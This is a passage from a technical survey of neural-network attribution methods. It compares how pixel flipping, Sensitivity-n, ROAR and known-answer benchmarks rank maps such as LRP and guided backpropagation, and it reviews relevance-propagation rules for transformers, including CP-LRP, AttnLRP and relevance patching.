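In the running example, the output starts at 1. Replacing x1 with zero leaves it at 1, and then replacing x2 with zero lowers it to 0, which gives an AOPC of 1/3. In the opposite order, the output rises to 6 and then falls to 0, which gives an AOPC of −4/3. The maps from LRP-0 (6, −5), the z+ rule (1, 0) and guided backpropagation (4, −4) all rank x1 first, so they all score 1/3, although they disagree about x2. The absolute gradient map (3, 5) ranks x2 first and scores −4/3, even though deleting x2 alone changes the output by 5 and deleting x1 alone doesn't change it. Pixel flipping gives higher scores to maps that rank evidence for the class first, and a map without signs can't distinguish evidence for the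 class from evidence against it.

Samek and colleagues tested CaffeNet and a scene classifier on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They replaced up to 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7 per cent of the image, with random values. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by the deconvnet. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1. On one set of scenes the gradient map did worse than a random order, which they attribute to the images coming from outside the classifier's training data.

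Some of LRP's lead may come from how Samek and colleagues combined the colour channels. They summed the channels of the LRP maps, which keeps the signs, but took a norm across the channels of the gradient and deconvnet maps, which removes them. Several of the researchers had also developed LRP. They did not test guided backpropagation, which later did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test.

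### Sensitivity-n

Pixel flipping uses only the order of the attributions. Ancona and colleagues proposed Sensitivity-n, which tests the attribution values. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the fall in the output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

For the running example at (2, 1), the table compares the actual fall in the output with the fall each map predicts. "Single occlusion" means deleting one feature at a time and using the resulting change in the output as that feature's attribution.

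| | x1 deleted | x2 deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Single occlusion | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Deleting x1 changes nothing while x2 is present but lowers the output by 6 once x2 is gone. A single number for x1 can't express both effects, so no map can be right in every column. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and single occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly.

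They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each n, up to about 80 per cent of the features, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the output, then averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The tasks included handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet with Inception v3, and film review classification. The comparison did not include guided backpropagation or the deconvnet.

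Single occlusion did best when n was small, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the joint effect of many features. A deletion test on one digit showed the same pattern. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, using the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it more. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a contribution, including LRP-ε, which the test can't distinguish from gradient × input in a ReLU network. On film reviews, a shallow network behaved almost linearly and all the methods agreed.

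### Retraining after deletion

A photograph with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because it has lost important information. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

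Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds on this. For each attribution method, they deleted the highest-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels from every training and test image, then trained five new networks from scratch on the modified images. A good ranking should make the accuracy fall quickly. They used a random ranking and an edge filter as controls, neither of which depends on the network.

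On ImageNet, a bird dataset and a food dataset, guided backpropagation, the gradient map and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they warn against treating their results for guided backpropagation and integrated gradients as representative of related methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove from CIFAR-10 images, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent were gone.

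These are poor results, but retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, a network computes x1 − x2 from x1 = z + η and x2 = η, where z is a signal and η a disturbance. If z and η are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of z, the network is always right. Setting x2 to zero makes the output z + η, which has the correct sign 75 per cent of the time. Retraining can't improve on this, because x1 alone contains no more information about the sign of z.

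If a third input, x3 = η, is added and the original network ignores it, deleting x2 still reduces that network's accuracy to 75 per cent. However, a network retrained without x2 can subtract x3 instead and be right every time. ROAR would then rate x2 as unimportant, although the original network depended on it, because the test measures whether the remaining data can replace the deleted information.

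Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and delete pixels in several stages, so that accuracy should drop once the last copy of some information is gone. In their own demonstration, the two questions have different answers. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained the signal, and deleted the other 12 first. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while that of the retrained models held until the informative inputs began to disappear. They consider the original model's early drop misleading. But a disturbance about ten times as strong as the signal affected all 16 inputs, so the original model probably did use the other 12 to cancel it.

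Photographs contain many near-copies of the same information, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how much this affects the scores. On a dataset of bird photographs, they deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle, without consulting any network, and then retrained:

| Share of image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
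|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle scores very well as an explanation on ROAR. Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently.

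This probably explains part of guided backpropagation's failure. Its maps concentrate on thin edges, so deleting the highest-ranked pixels leaves many of their neighbours in place. The deleted pixels may also leave an outline in the average colour, from which a new network could learn the object's shape. Song and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, so their results don't measure how much this contributes to its poor score.

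### Signals and weights

A test can avoid deletion by using a task with a known answer, but "the answer" can mean two things. In the example of the signal and the disturbance, it could be the direction in which the signal changes the inputs, (1, 0), or the network's weights, (1, −1).

If the disturbance in x1 doubles, so that x1 = z + 2η, the weights must change to (1, −2). The gradient is now larger in magnitude for x2, which contains no signal, while the direction of the signal is still (1, 0). In general, the weights of such a model must be at right angles to the disturbance, so their direction depends as much on the disturbance as on the signal. The PatternNet formula recovers (1, 0) here as well.

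At z = 1 and η = 1, the second version has the inputs (3, 1) and the LRP-0 map is (3, −2). A benchmark based on the signal's known location would count the −2 as an error, but a deletion test would support that value, since the network's accuracy without x2 is only about 65 per cent.

### Networks with weights set by hand

For images, researchers have trained networks on datasets in which they know the relevant objects, such as the CLEVR-XAI benchmark (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022). Zhang, Li and colleagues object in *AttributionLab* (2023) that a network can solve such a task without using all the features the task's designers intended. They trained a network to distinguish two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one at the edge. It classified both correctly, but further tests showed that it used only the small shapes. This is an extreme case, with one training image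 per class, but it shows that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which features a network uses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their building block is

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which for whole numbers is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for i = 5 from the version for i = 4 gives a detector for the number 5. Combinations of such units can recognise a colour, count pixels or compute a remainder.

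One network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so all white pixels matter equally and black pixels don't matter. LRP marked the white pixels almost perfectly and ranked first among 11 maps, including a random and a constant control. Guided backpropagation ranked fifth because it found most of the white pixels but also marked black pixels among them. In a test that adds pixels in the order of their attribution, LRP reached the best possible score of 0.975, compared with 0.902 for guided backpropagation and 0.500 for random values.

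The task suits LRP unusually well because black has the value zero here, so the common LRP rules give black pixels no relevance whatever the network does. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so a counting unit activated by at least one white pixel also sends its signal back to the black pixels beside it. That signal is meaningful, because turning one of those black pixels white would change the count. Zhang and colleagues mark it as an error because their reference describes contributions, not sensitivity.

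In a second task, the network identifies the most common of four colours on a dark grey background. Pixels of that colour are evidence for the decision, and pixels of the other three are evidence against it. Guided backpropagation and LRP both marked only the most common colour. This fits with guided backpropagation, which removes negative signals, but it can't be a general property of LRP, because LRP-0 and several other rules assign negative relevance.

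Zhang and colleagues also used this task to check the deletion tests. They added channels that respond to any colour the network was not built for and disturb the count, imitating how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing pixels with black, as deletion tests often do, activates these channels. The researchers then compared each test's ranking of methods with the ranking from the known answers. With the extra channels, the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-n. For insertion, which adds pixels to a black image, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

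These exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the ranks that Zhang and colleagues list for the eight methods instead give correlations of 0.67 and −0.19 for deletion. The two cases also use different references, all relevant pixels in one and only those of the winning colour in the other. Both sets of figures still suggest that deletion tests are less reliable when the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs.

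### A physical system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, derived reference attributions from the known equations of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection with three variables, x, y and z. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. The first reference was the sensitivities that a correct model should have, computed from the equations alone. They multiplied these sensitivities by the state to get a second reference, for gradient × input and LRP, and averaged them along a path from a baseline to get a third, for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

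The signed gradients were almost uncorrelated with the attributions from gradient × input and LRP, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. For example, in one of the equations the rate of change of x is 10(y − x), so its derivatives with respect to x and y are always −10 and 10. Multiplying these by the inputs gives contributions of −50 and 80 at x = 5, y = 8, but 50 and −80 at x = −5, y = −8. The system visits both sides equally often, so over many states the sign of a contribution has no fixed relation to the sign of the derivative. A forecaster would use the derivative to find how an error in today's measurement would spread, and the contribution to find how today's departure from the average shaped the forecast.

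The choice of LRP rule also mattered. LRP-ε and LRP-γ had correlations of about 0.95 with gradient × input. The correlation was only 0.68 with the z+ rule, even though Higgs and colleagues used that rule in a single layer and LRP-ε in the rest. They consider rules that favour positive contributions risky for physical predictions, where opposing tendencies often balance each other.

Most methods agreed well with the reference of their own type, but this is weaker support than it appears, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is used to judge. More surprisingly, the network's explanations differed most from the physical references in the stable regions of the system, where its forecasts were best. The gradient map is the exact derivative of the network, so where it differs from the reference, the network must have learned the wrong sensitivities. Its forecasts hardly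 suffered because small errors grow so slowly in those regions. A physical reference therefore tests the network and the attribution method together.

### Finding shortcuts

Attribution maps can also reveal features that people didn't know were relevant. In a well-known case, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) credits this example to a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues. Such a classifier can score well on test images that contain the same tag and fail on others. Similarly, a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks in the X-rays that differed between hospitals.

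Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps into clusters. If most heatmaps for horse images highlight the animal but one cluster highlights a corner, the network may be using a second strategy to recognize horses. A person still has to inspect that cluster and decide whether the highlighted feature is legitimate. Replacing the tag in that corner and checking whether the prediction changes would then show whether the network uses it.

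Delzer and Bender tested this approach with little data and a shortcut that appears in almost every image of a class. They used LRP and SpRAy to divide the images into groups with and without the shortcut, because most methods for repairing a network need these labels. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images lacked the shortcut. Repair methods based on explanations generally did better than others. The most consistent of them uses images altered to change the network's decision and doesn't need group labels.

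Looking for shortcuts requires different things of a map than a deletion test does. Guided backpropagation may redraw the sharp edges of a copyright tag even if the network ignores the tag, so seeing one in the map is weak evidence of a shortcut. LRP is more informative if its rules respond to the class, because one can then check whether the tag counts toward "horse" in particular, rather than equally toward every class.

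### Why the rankings differ

The same maps can rank very differently even on one network and one set of images. These are the ranks of three methods, out of eight, in Zhang and colleagues' task with four colours, where the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar ones:

| Method | Known relevant pixels | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
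| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Integrated gradients ranked first in the insertion and deletion tests but second to last against the known answers. Its baseline was black, and both tests used black as the replacement colour, so the method and the tests were measuring much the same change. The actual background was dark grey, so every background pixel differed from the baseline and could receive attribution, which was scored as an error against the known answers. With the correct baseline, the method's precision improved considerably. Guided backpropagation ranked first in Sensitivity-n, but this ranking is less meaningful than it seems because the curves of several methods crossed repeatedly as n changed.

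The size of the deleted areas also affects the results. Single occlusion measures the effect of deleting one feature exactly, but it becomes less accurate for larger sets. ROAR gives better scores to maps that delete whole regions than to maps that delete the same number of scattered pixels. The sign of an attribution affects pixel flipping but not a test that compares only the locations of bright pixels. A score for LRP may also depend on the propagation rule used, as the z+ rule's results on Lorenz-63 show.

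Guided backpropagation can therefore do well in an occlusion test and still fail the randomisation test. In a photograph with one main object, covering that object lowers the score of the correct class, so a map that outlines it will rank useful regions first, even if it would outline the same object for every class. Deletion tests usually don't reveal whether the map changes with the class, because they only use the map for the predicted class.

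## Relevance propagation in transformers, 2021–2026

A transformer represents each token of a text, or each patch of an image, by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. The tokens exchange information in attention layers. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each row of A contains positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output for a token is the average of the values under those weights. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately. In many recent models, they also multiply one computed vector by another, which acts as a gate. Normalisation layers divide each vector by its own standard deviation (LayerNorm) or root mean square (RMSNorm).

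LRP's older rules distribute relevance among the terms of a sum with fixed weights. They do not specify how to distribute it through a product of two computed quantities, a softmax, or a division by a quantity that depends on the whole input.

### Products, normalisation and softmax

Suppose the last step of the running example multiplied units 1 and 2 instead of adding their contributions. At (2, 1), h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so the output would be 3. This relevance could go to either unit or to both, and LRP-0 could then carry it to the inputs:

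| Treatment of the product | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Map |
|---|---|---|
| h1 counts as a constant | 0, 3 | (2, 1) |
| h2 counts as a constant | 3, 0 | (6, −3) |
| Each factor gets half | 1.5, 1.5 | (4, −1) |

All three maps sum to 3, so conservation does not determine which is right, and they disagree about whether x2 raises the output.

Gradient × input avoids the choice but counts the output twice. The derivative of uv with respect to u is v, so u gets u·v. Likewise, v gets v·u, so the total is 2uv. In the example, the map is (8, −2), which sums to 6. Halving the derivatives at the product restores the correct sum and gives the third row of the table.

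Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Multiplying a vector by a positive number t doesn't change its normalised version, so f(tx) = f(x). Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = 0, so gradient × input always sums to zero. For example, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4). For the second output, 1.4, gradient × input assigns the two inputs contributions of −0.028 and 0.028. Practical normalisation layers add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this hardly changes the result.

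When all N of its inputs are zero, the softmax still gives each a weight of 1/N. Part of its output therefore cannot be attributed to the inputs, like the 0.5 that a sigmoid returns at zero.

### From attention maps to constant attention weights

Researchers first used LRP in transformers for narrower purposes. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure the relevance of attention heads, without continuing the backward pass to the input tokens. A common alternative, attention rollout, multiplied the attention matrices of all layers together. The result shows which tokens could have exchanged information but is the same for every output class.

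Chefer and colleagues made such maps specific to a class in two papers from 2021. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), the first method weights the attention maps by a combination of gradients and LRP-like relevance before combining the layers. The second omits the relevance. It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. Chefer and colleagues found that this simpler version worked better in layers where one sequence attends to another.

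The second method, by Chefer and colleagues, is the nearest counterpart to guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation has little to act on in transformers without ReLUs. Both methods discard negative signals, and Achtibat and colleagues object that Chefer's method therefore ignores evidence against an output. But Chefer's method discards negative products only after computing the ordinary gradient, whereas guided backpropagation alters the gradient during the backward pass.

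Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, returned to LRP proper and aimed to conserve relevance. They treat two quantities as constants in the backward pass:

- The attention weights A. The product AV then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and all its relevance goes to the values.
- The denominator of each normalisation layer. For the vector (1, 7), the second output is then 7/5 with a fixed 5, so the second input gets the whole 1.4.

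Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". It conserves relevance and avoids propagating it through the softmax, but assigns no relevance to queries and keys. If a head copies a name from earlier in a sentence, CP-LRP can credit the name, but the words that made the head attend to the name get no credit through that head.

Treating the denominator as constant also ignores how each entry affects the other outputs through the root mean square. Increasing the first entry of (1, 7) would raise the root mean square and slightly lower the second output, but the first entry gets zero relevance for that output.

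### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. Their method, AttnLRP, uses LRP-ε for layers with fixed weights and passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. It adds three rules:

1. In a product of N factors, each factor gets 1/N of the relevance. For attention, this means half to the weights and half to the values, and likewise for queries and keys.
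2. In a softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i, input i gets x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j), where R_i is the relevance of output i.
3. A normalisation layer passes relevance straight through, as if its denominator were constant.

A head with two tokens illustrates the first two rules. Its values are the scalars 2 and 1, and its softmax inputs are 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The head outputs 0.75·2 + 0.25·1 = 1.75. CP-LRP assigns the two values relevances of 1.5 and 0.25. AttnLRP assigns them half as much, 0.75 and 0.125, and assigns the same amounts to the two attention weights. The softmax rule then converts the weights' total relevance of 0.875 into 0.10 for the first softmax input and 0 for the second.

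The other 0.77 is left out of the map. Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to a hidden bias, since the softmax would have produced an output anyway. They report that most earlier attempts to force conservation through the softmax can become numerically unstable. This is a reasonable defence, but in this example only 0.98 of the head's 1.75 continues towards the input, so token scores under AttnLRP need not add up to the explained logit.

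Achtibat and colleagues derive all three rules from Taylor expansions, in the tradition of deep Taylor decomposition. For a product uv, expanding at the input gives uv to each factor and −uv to a bias. Distributing this bias equally leaves each factor with uv/2, which is also its Shapley value when zero stands for an absent factor. For the softmax, they also expand at the input but leave the bias in place. For normalisation, they expand at zero and either leave out the bias or distribute it. They argue that only functions with a nonzero output at zero input should have a bias. The reference point still varies between operations, a freedom that Sixt and Landgraf had criticised. Tests are still needed to show whether the rules work.

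### AttnLRP on vision and language models

Achtibat and colleagues removed image regions or tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They used the area between the two output curves as the score, so a random order scores about zero. The table shows results for the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and the language model LLaMA 2-7b, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles.

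| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Chefer's second method | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored highest in all three columns, but for different reasons on images and text. On ViT-B-16, AttnLRP also used LRP-γ in the layers with fixed weights. Adding LRP-γ to CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. The treatment of positive and negative weights therefore mattered much more on images than the treatment of attention. On LLaMA 2, where both methods used LRP-ε, the new attention rules clearly improved the score.

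Achtibat and colleagues also tested question answering by checking whether the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer. With Flan-T5-XL, it did for 94 per cent of questions with AttnLRP and 91 per cent with CP-LRP. With Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96 and 50 per cent. Mixtral has more operations that the two methods handle differently, because it uses a softmax to route tokens to specialised subnetworks and has gates in its feed-forward layers. Chefer's second method reached 91 per cent on Mixtral and equalled AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL, though it spread more relevance over the background.

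One backward pass also computes a relevance for every hidden unit. Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the small language model Phi-1.5 produced "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues found a highly relevant unit in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in "the candy store". This confirms that the two units influence the output in the expected direction, but it doesn't test whether units with low relevance matter less.

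### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

The first AttnLRP software calculated relevance explicitly at every operation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that gradient × input gives the same result after a few changes to the forward code. The changes leave every output as it was and only alter which quantities the backward pass treats as constants. In PyTorch, the function `detach` marks such a constant:

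```
def activation(z):
    return z * (f(z) / z).detach()

def product(u, v):
    return 0.5 * u * v + (0.5 * u * v).detach()

def normalise(x):
    return x / rms(x).detach()
```

An implementation has to set the first function to zero when z is zero, to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient × input. CP-LRP detaches the attention weights instead of halving the product. Layers with fixed weights keep their ordinary gradient, which gives LRP-0.

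At activation functions, AttnLRP replaces the derivative f′(z) with f(z)/z, the same ratio that Ancona and colleagues had found for LRP-ε. The LLaMA models use the SiLU function, f(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, so the ratio is σ(z). At z = −1, the ratio is 0.27 and the derivative is 0.07. At z = −2, they are 0.12 and −0.09. AttnLRP therefore passes more signal than the gradient through moderately negative units, and keeps the signal's sign where the gradient would reverse it.

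LXT, the library for AttnLRP, now offers both implementations, and its project page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, recommends the modified gradient. A user patches the model, runs an ordinary backward pass from a logit and multiplies the gradient at any layer by the activation there. Arras and colleagues found their own version of this approach 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's explicit code on BERT, an older language model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

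LXT supports several model families, but its project page warns that attributions on Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token and that, on GPT-2, the method works best when it explains the difference between two logits. The page also states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement. In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", the subject "keys" takes "are" even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. They collected about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and its verb. They used the methods to attribute the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

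| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

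ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants, uses forward passes and does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. It performed best on GPT-2, but AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures share most of their components. Llama's gated feed-forward layers are one difference, but CP-LRP's weaker result on Llama does not show that they caused the reversal.

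The test supports modifying the gradient in recent models. On Llama, gradient × input was only moderately better than chance, while AttnLRP, which treats three kinds of operation differently, placed the subject among the top two tokens in nearly nine of ten sentences. The result depends on the assumption that the models use the subject to choose the verb. This is plausible because they chose the correct verb in 92 to 97 per cent of cases despite the misleading nouns, but other words in a sentence can also indicate whether its subject is plural.

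A fourth measure, which required positive relevance on the subject and none elsewhere, gave very different results. Gradient × input scored between 0.50 and 0.61, about the level of random values, and all other methods scored below chance. Arras and colleagues conclude that relevance should not be expected to change sign between the subject and the other words. A positive score on a token is therefore weak evidence unless it is also large compared with the scores on other tokens.

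### Equivalent networks with different maps

Dividing a product equally has a side effect when there are more than two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, consider the function x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The relevance depends on which two factors the network multiplies first:

| Computation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
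| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same maps. If the network computed the whole product in one operation, AttnLRP's rule for N factors would give each input a relevance of 8, the same value that integrated gradients gives from a zero baseline.

Attention contains such a triple product. Without the softmax, one can compute its output as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). You et al. trained networks of this kind on small images of handwritten digits, using the same weights for both versions. The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while the integrated gradients maps were identical. The experiment shows that the rule depends on the implementation, but it doesn't measure how much this affects ordinary language models, because the softmax in a standard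 transformer prevents this particular regrouping.

Researchers had solved a similar problem in batch-normalised convolutional networks by merging each normalisation layer with the preceding convolution before applying LRP. This doesn't work for LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which compute a new denominator for every input.

You and colleagues also tested how well the methods predict the effect of leaving out a single token. They masked one token at a time in BERT and correlated the resulting changes in the logit with the attributions. They used two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). The "deletion gap" below is the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, and higher is better.

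| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one token | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP matched the single-token effects much better than AttnLRP on SST but hardly better on IMDB. When You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP, the correlation rose most in the middle and later layers.

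They blame the softmax rule for much of AttnLRP's disadvantage and suggest two mechanisms. The first is that softmax inputs close to zero still produce even attention weights, so the rule would spread relevance evenly over tokens that contributed nothing. But the rule multiplies by the softmax input, so an input of zero gets no relevance. The second mechanism is more convincing. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current input, and this slope can be a poor guide to what happens when a token disappears entirely. The comparison can't confirm either mechanism, because CP-LRP not only skips the softmax but also sends all of each attention product's relevance to the values, instead of half.

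The deletion gaps also cast doubt on single-token removal as the standard. On both datasets, ranking tokens by the effect of removing each one alone gave a smaller gap than either LRP method, even though this ranking measures each single removal exactly. Ancona and colleagues had found a similar pattern with pixels. CP-LRP seems the better choice for predicting the effect of removing one word from a short sentence. For the joint effect of removing many words, neither LRP method was consistently better in these results.

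### Relevance for positions

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens, so a transformer needs information about their order. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Many recent ones use rotary encoding, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding and so violate conservation. For example, if a model adds the token and position vectors, and one entry of the sum gets 3 from the token and 1 from its position, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 8 into 6 for the token and 2 for the position. A map that reports only the token's share omits the 2, so it doesn't show that the position mattered.

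Bakish and colleagues therefore explain the output in terms of token-position pairs. They derive separate rules for learned, fixed and rotary positional encodings, and report that their method significantly outperforms earlier ones on vision and language tasks, including with LLaMA 3. The conservation argument holds regardless of these results. How much the extra relevance changes the ranking of tokens probably depends on the task, since word order matters more for identifying who bit whom than for judging the tone of a film review.

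### Rules for single operations

Every new architecture has so far needed its own LRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which is meant to avoid this by defining rules for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for computing gradients. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92 per cent of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including a speech recogniser and Mamba, a sequence model without attention.

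The main technical difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so PyTorch stores neither, but an LRP rule needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder, called a promise, and continues the backward pass until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and completes the postponed steps.

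Lee and Millan Arias report a deletion score of 1.77 for a VGG network, compared with 1.69 for existing software, and equal performance on a vision transformer. In question answering, the most relevant token was in the answer in 93.70 per cent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per cent for Flan-T5-large. Their software covers nearly all nodes, which shows that it runs on many models but does not show that its rules suit them.

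For example, the rule they suggest for addition divides relevance in proportion to absolute values, |a| and |b|, which Bach and colleagues had given as their example of a misleading rule. The result also depends on the order of addition. In the sum 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, the final term gets a relevance of 1 if the program adds 5 and −4 first, but 0.15 if it adds −4 and 1 first. LRP-0 gives it 1 in both cases. Transformers contain many such sums because they add the output of each layer to a running total, called the residual stream.

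### Relevance patching

Some researchers use relevance to find which components of a language model produce a behaviour, rather than which tokens influenced it. The standard method for finding such components is activation patching, which runs the model on an original prompt and a changed one, copies one component's activation from the changed run into the original run, and records how the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly but requires a separate run for every component.

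Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient c, which gives a unit's relevance when multiplied by its activation. Its rules treat attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants, as CP-LRP does, and halve the signal at gates, as AttnLRP does.

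They tested this on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". In the changed prompt, the two names swap roles. Over 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, they correlated both estimates with the results of activation patching. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for relevance patching. This is the most striking case they report, but relevance patching was better across the models, especially for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

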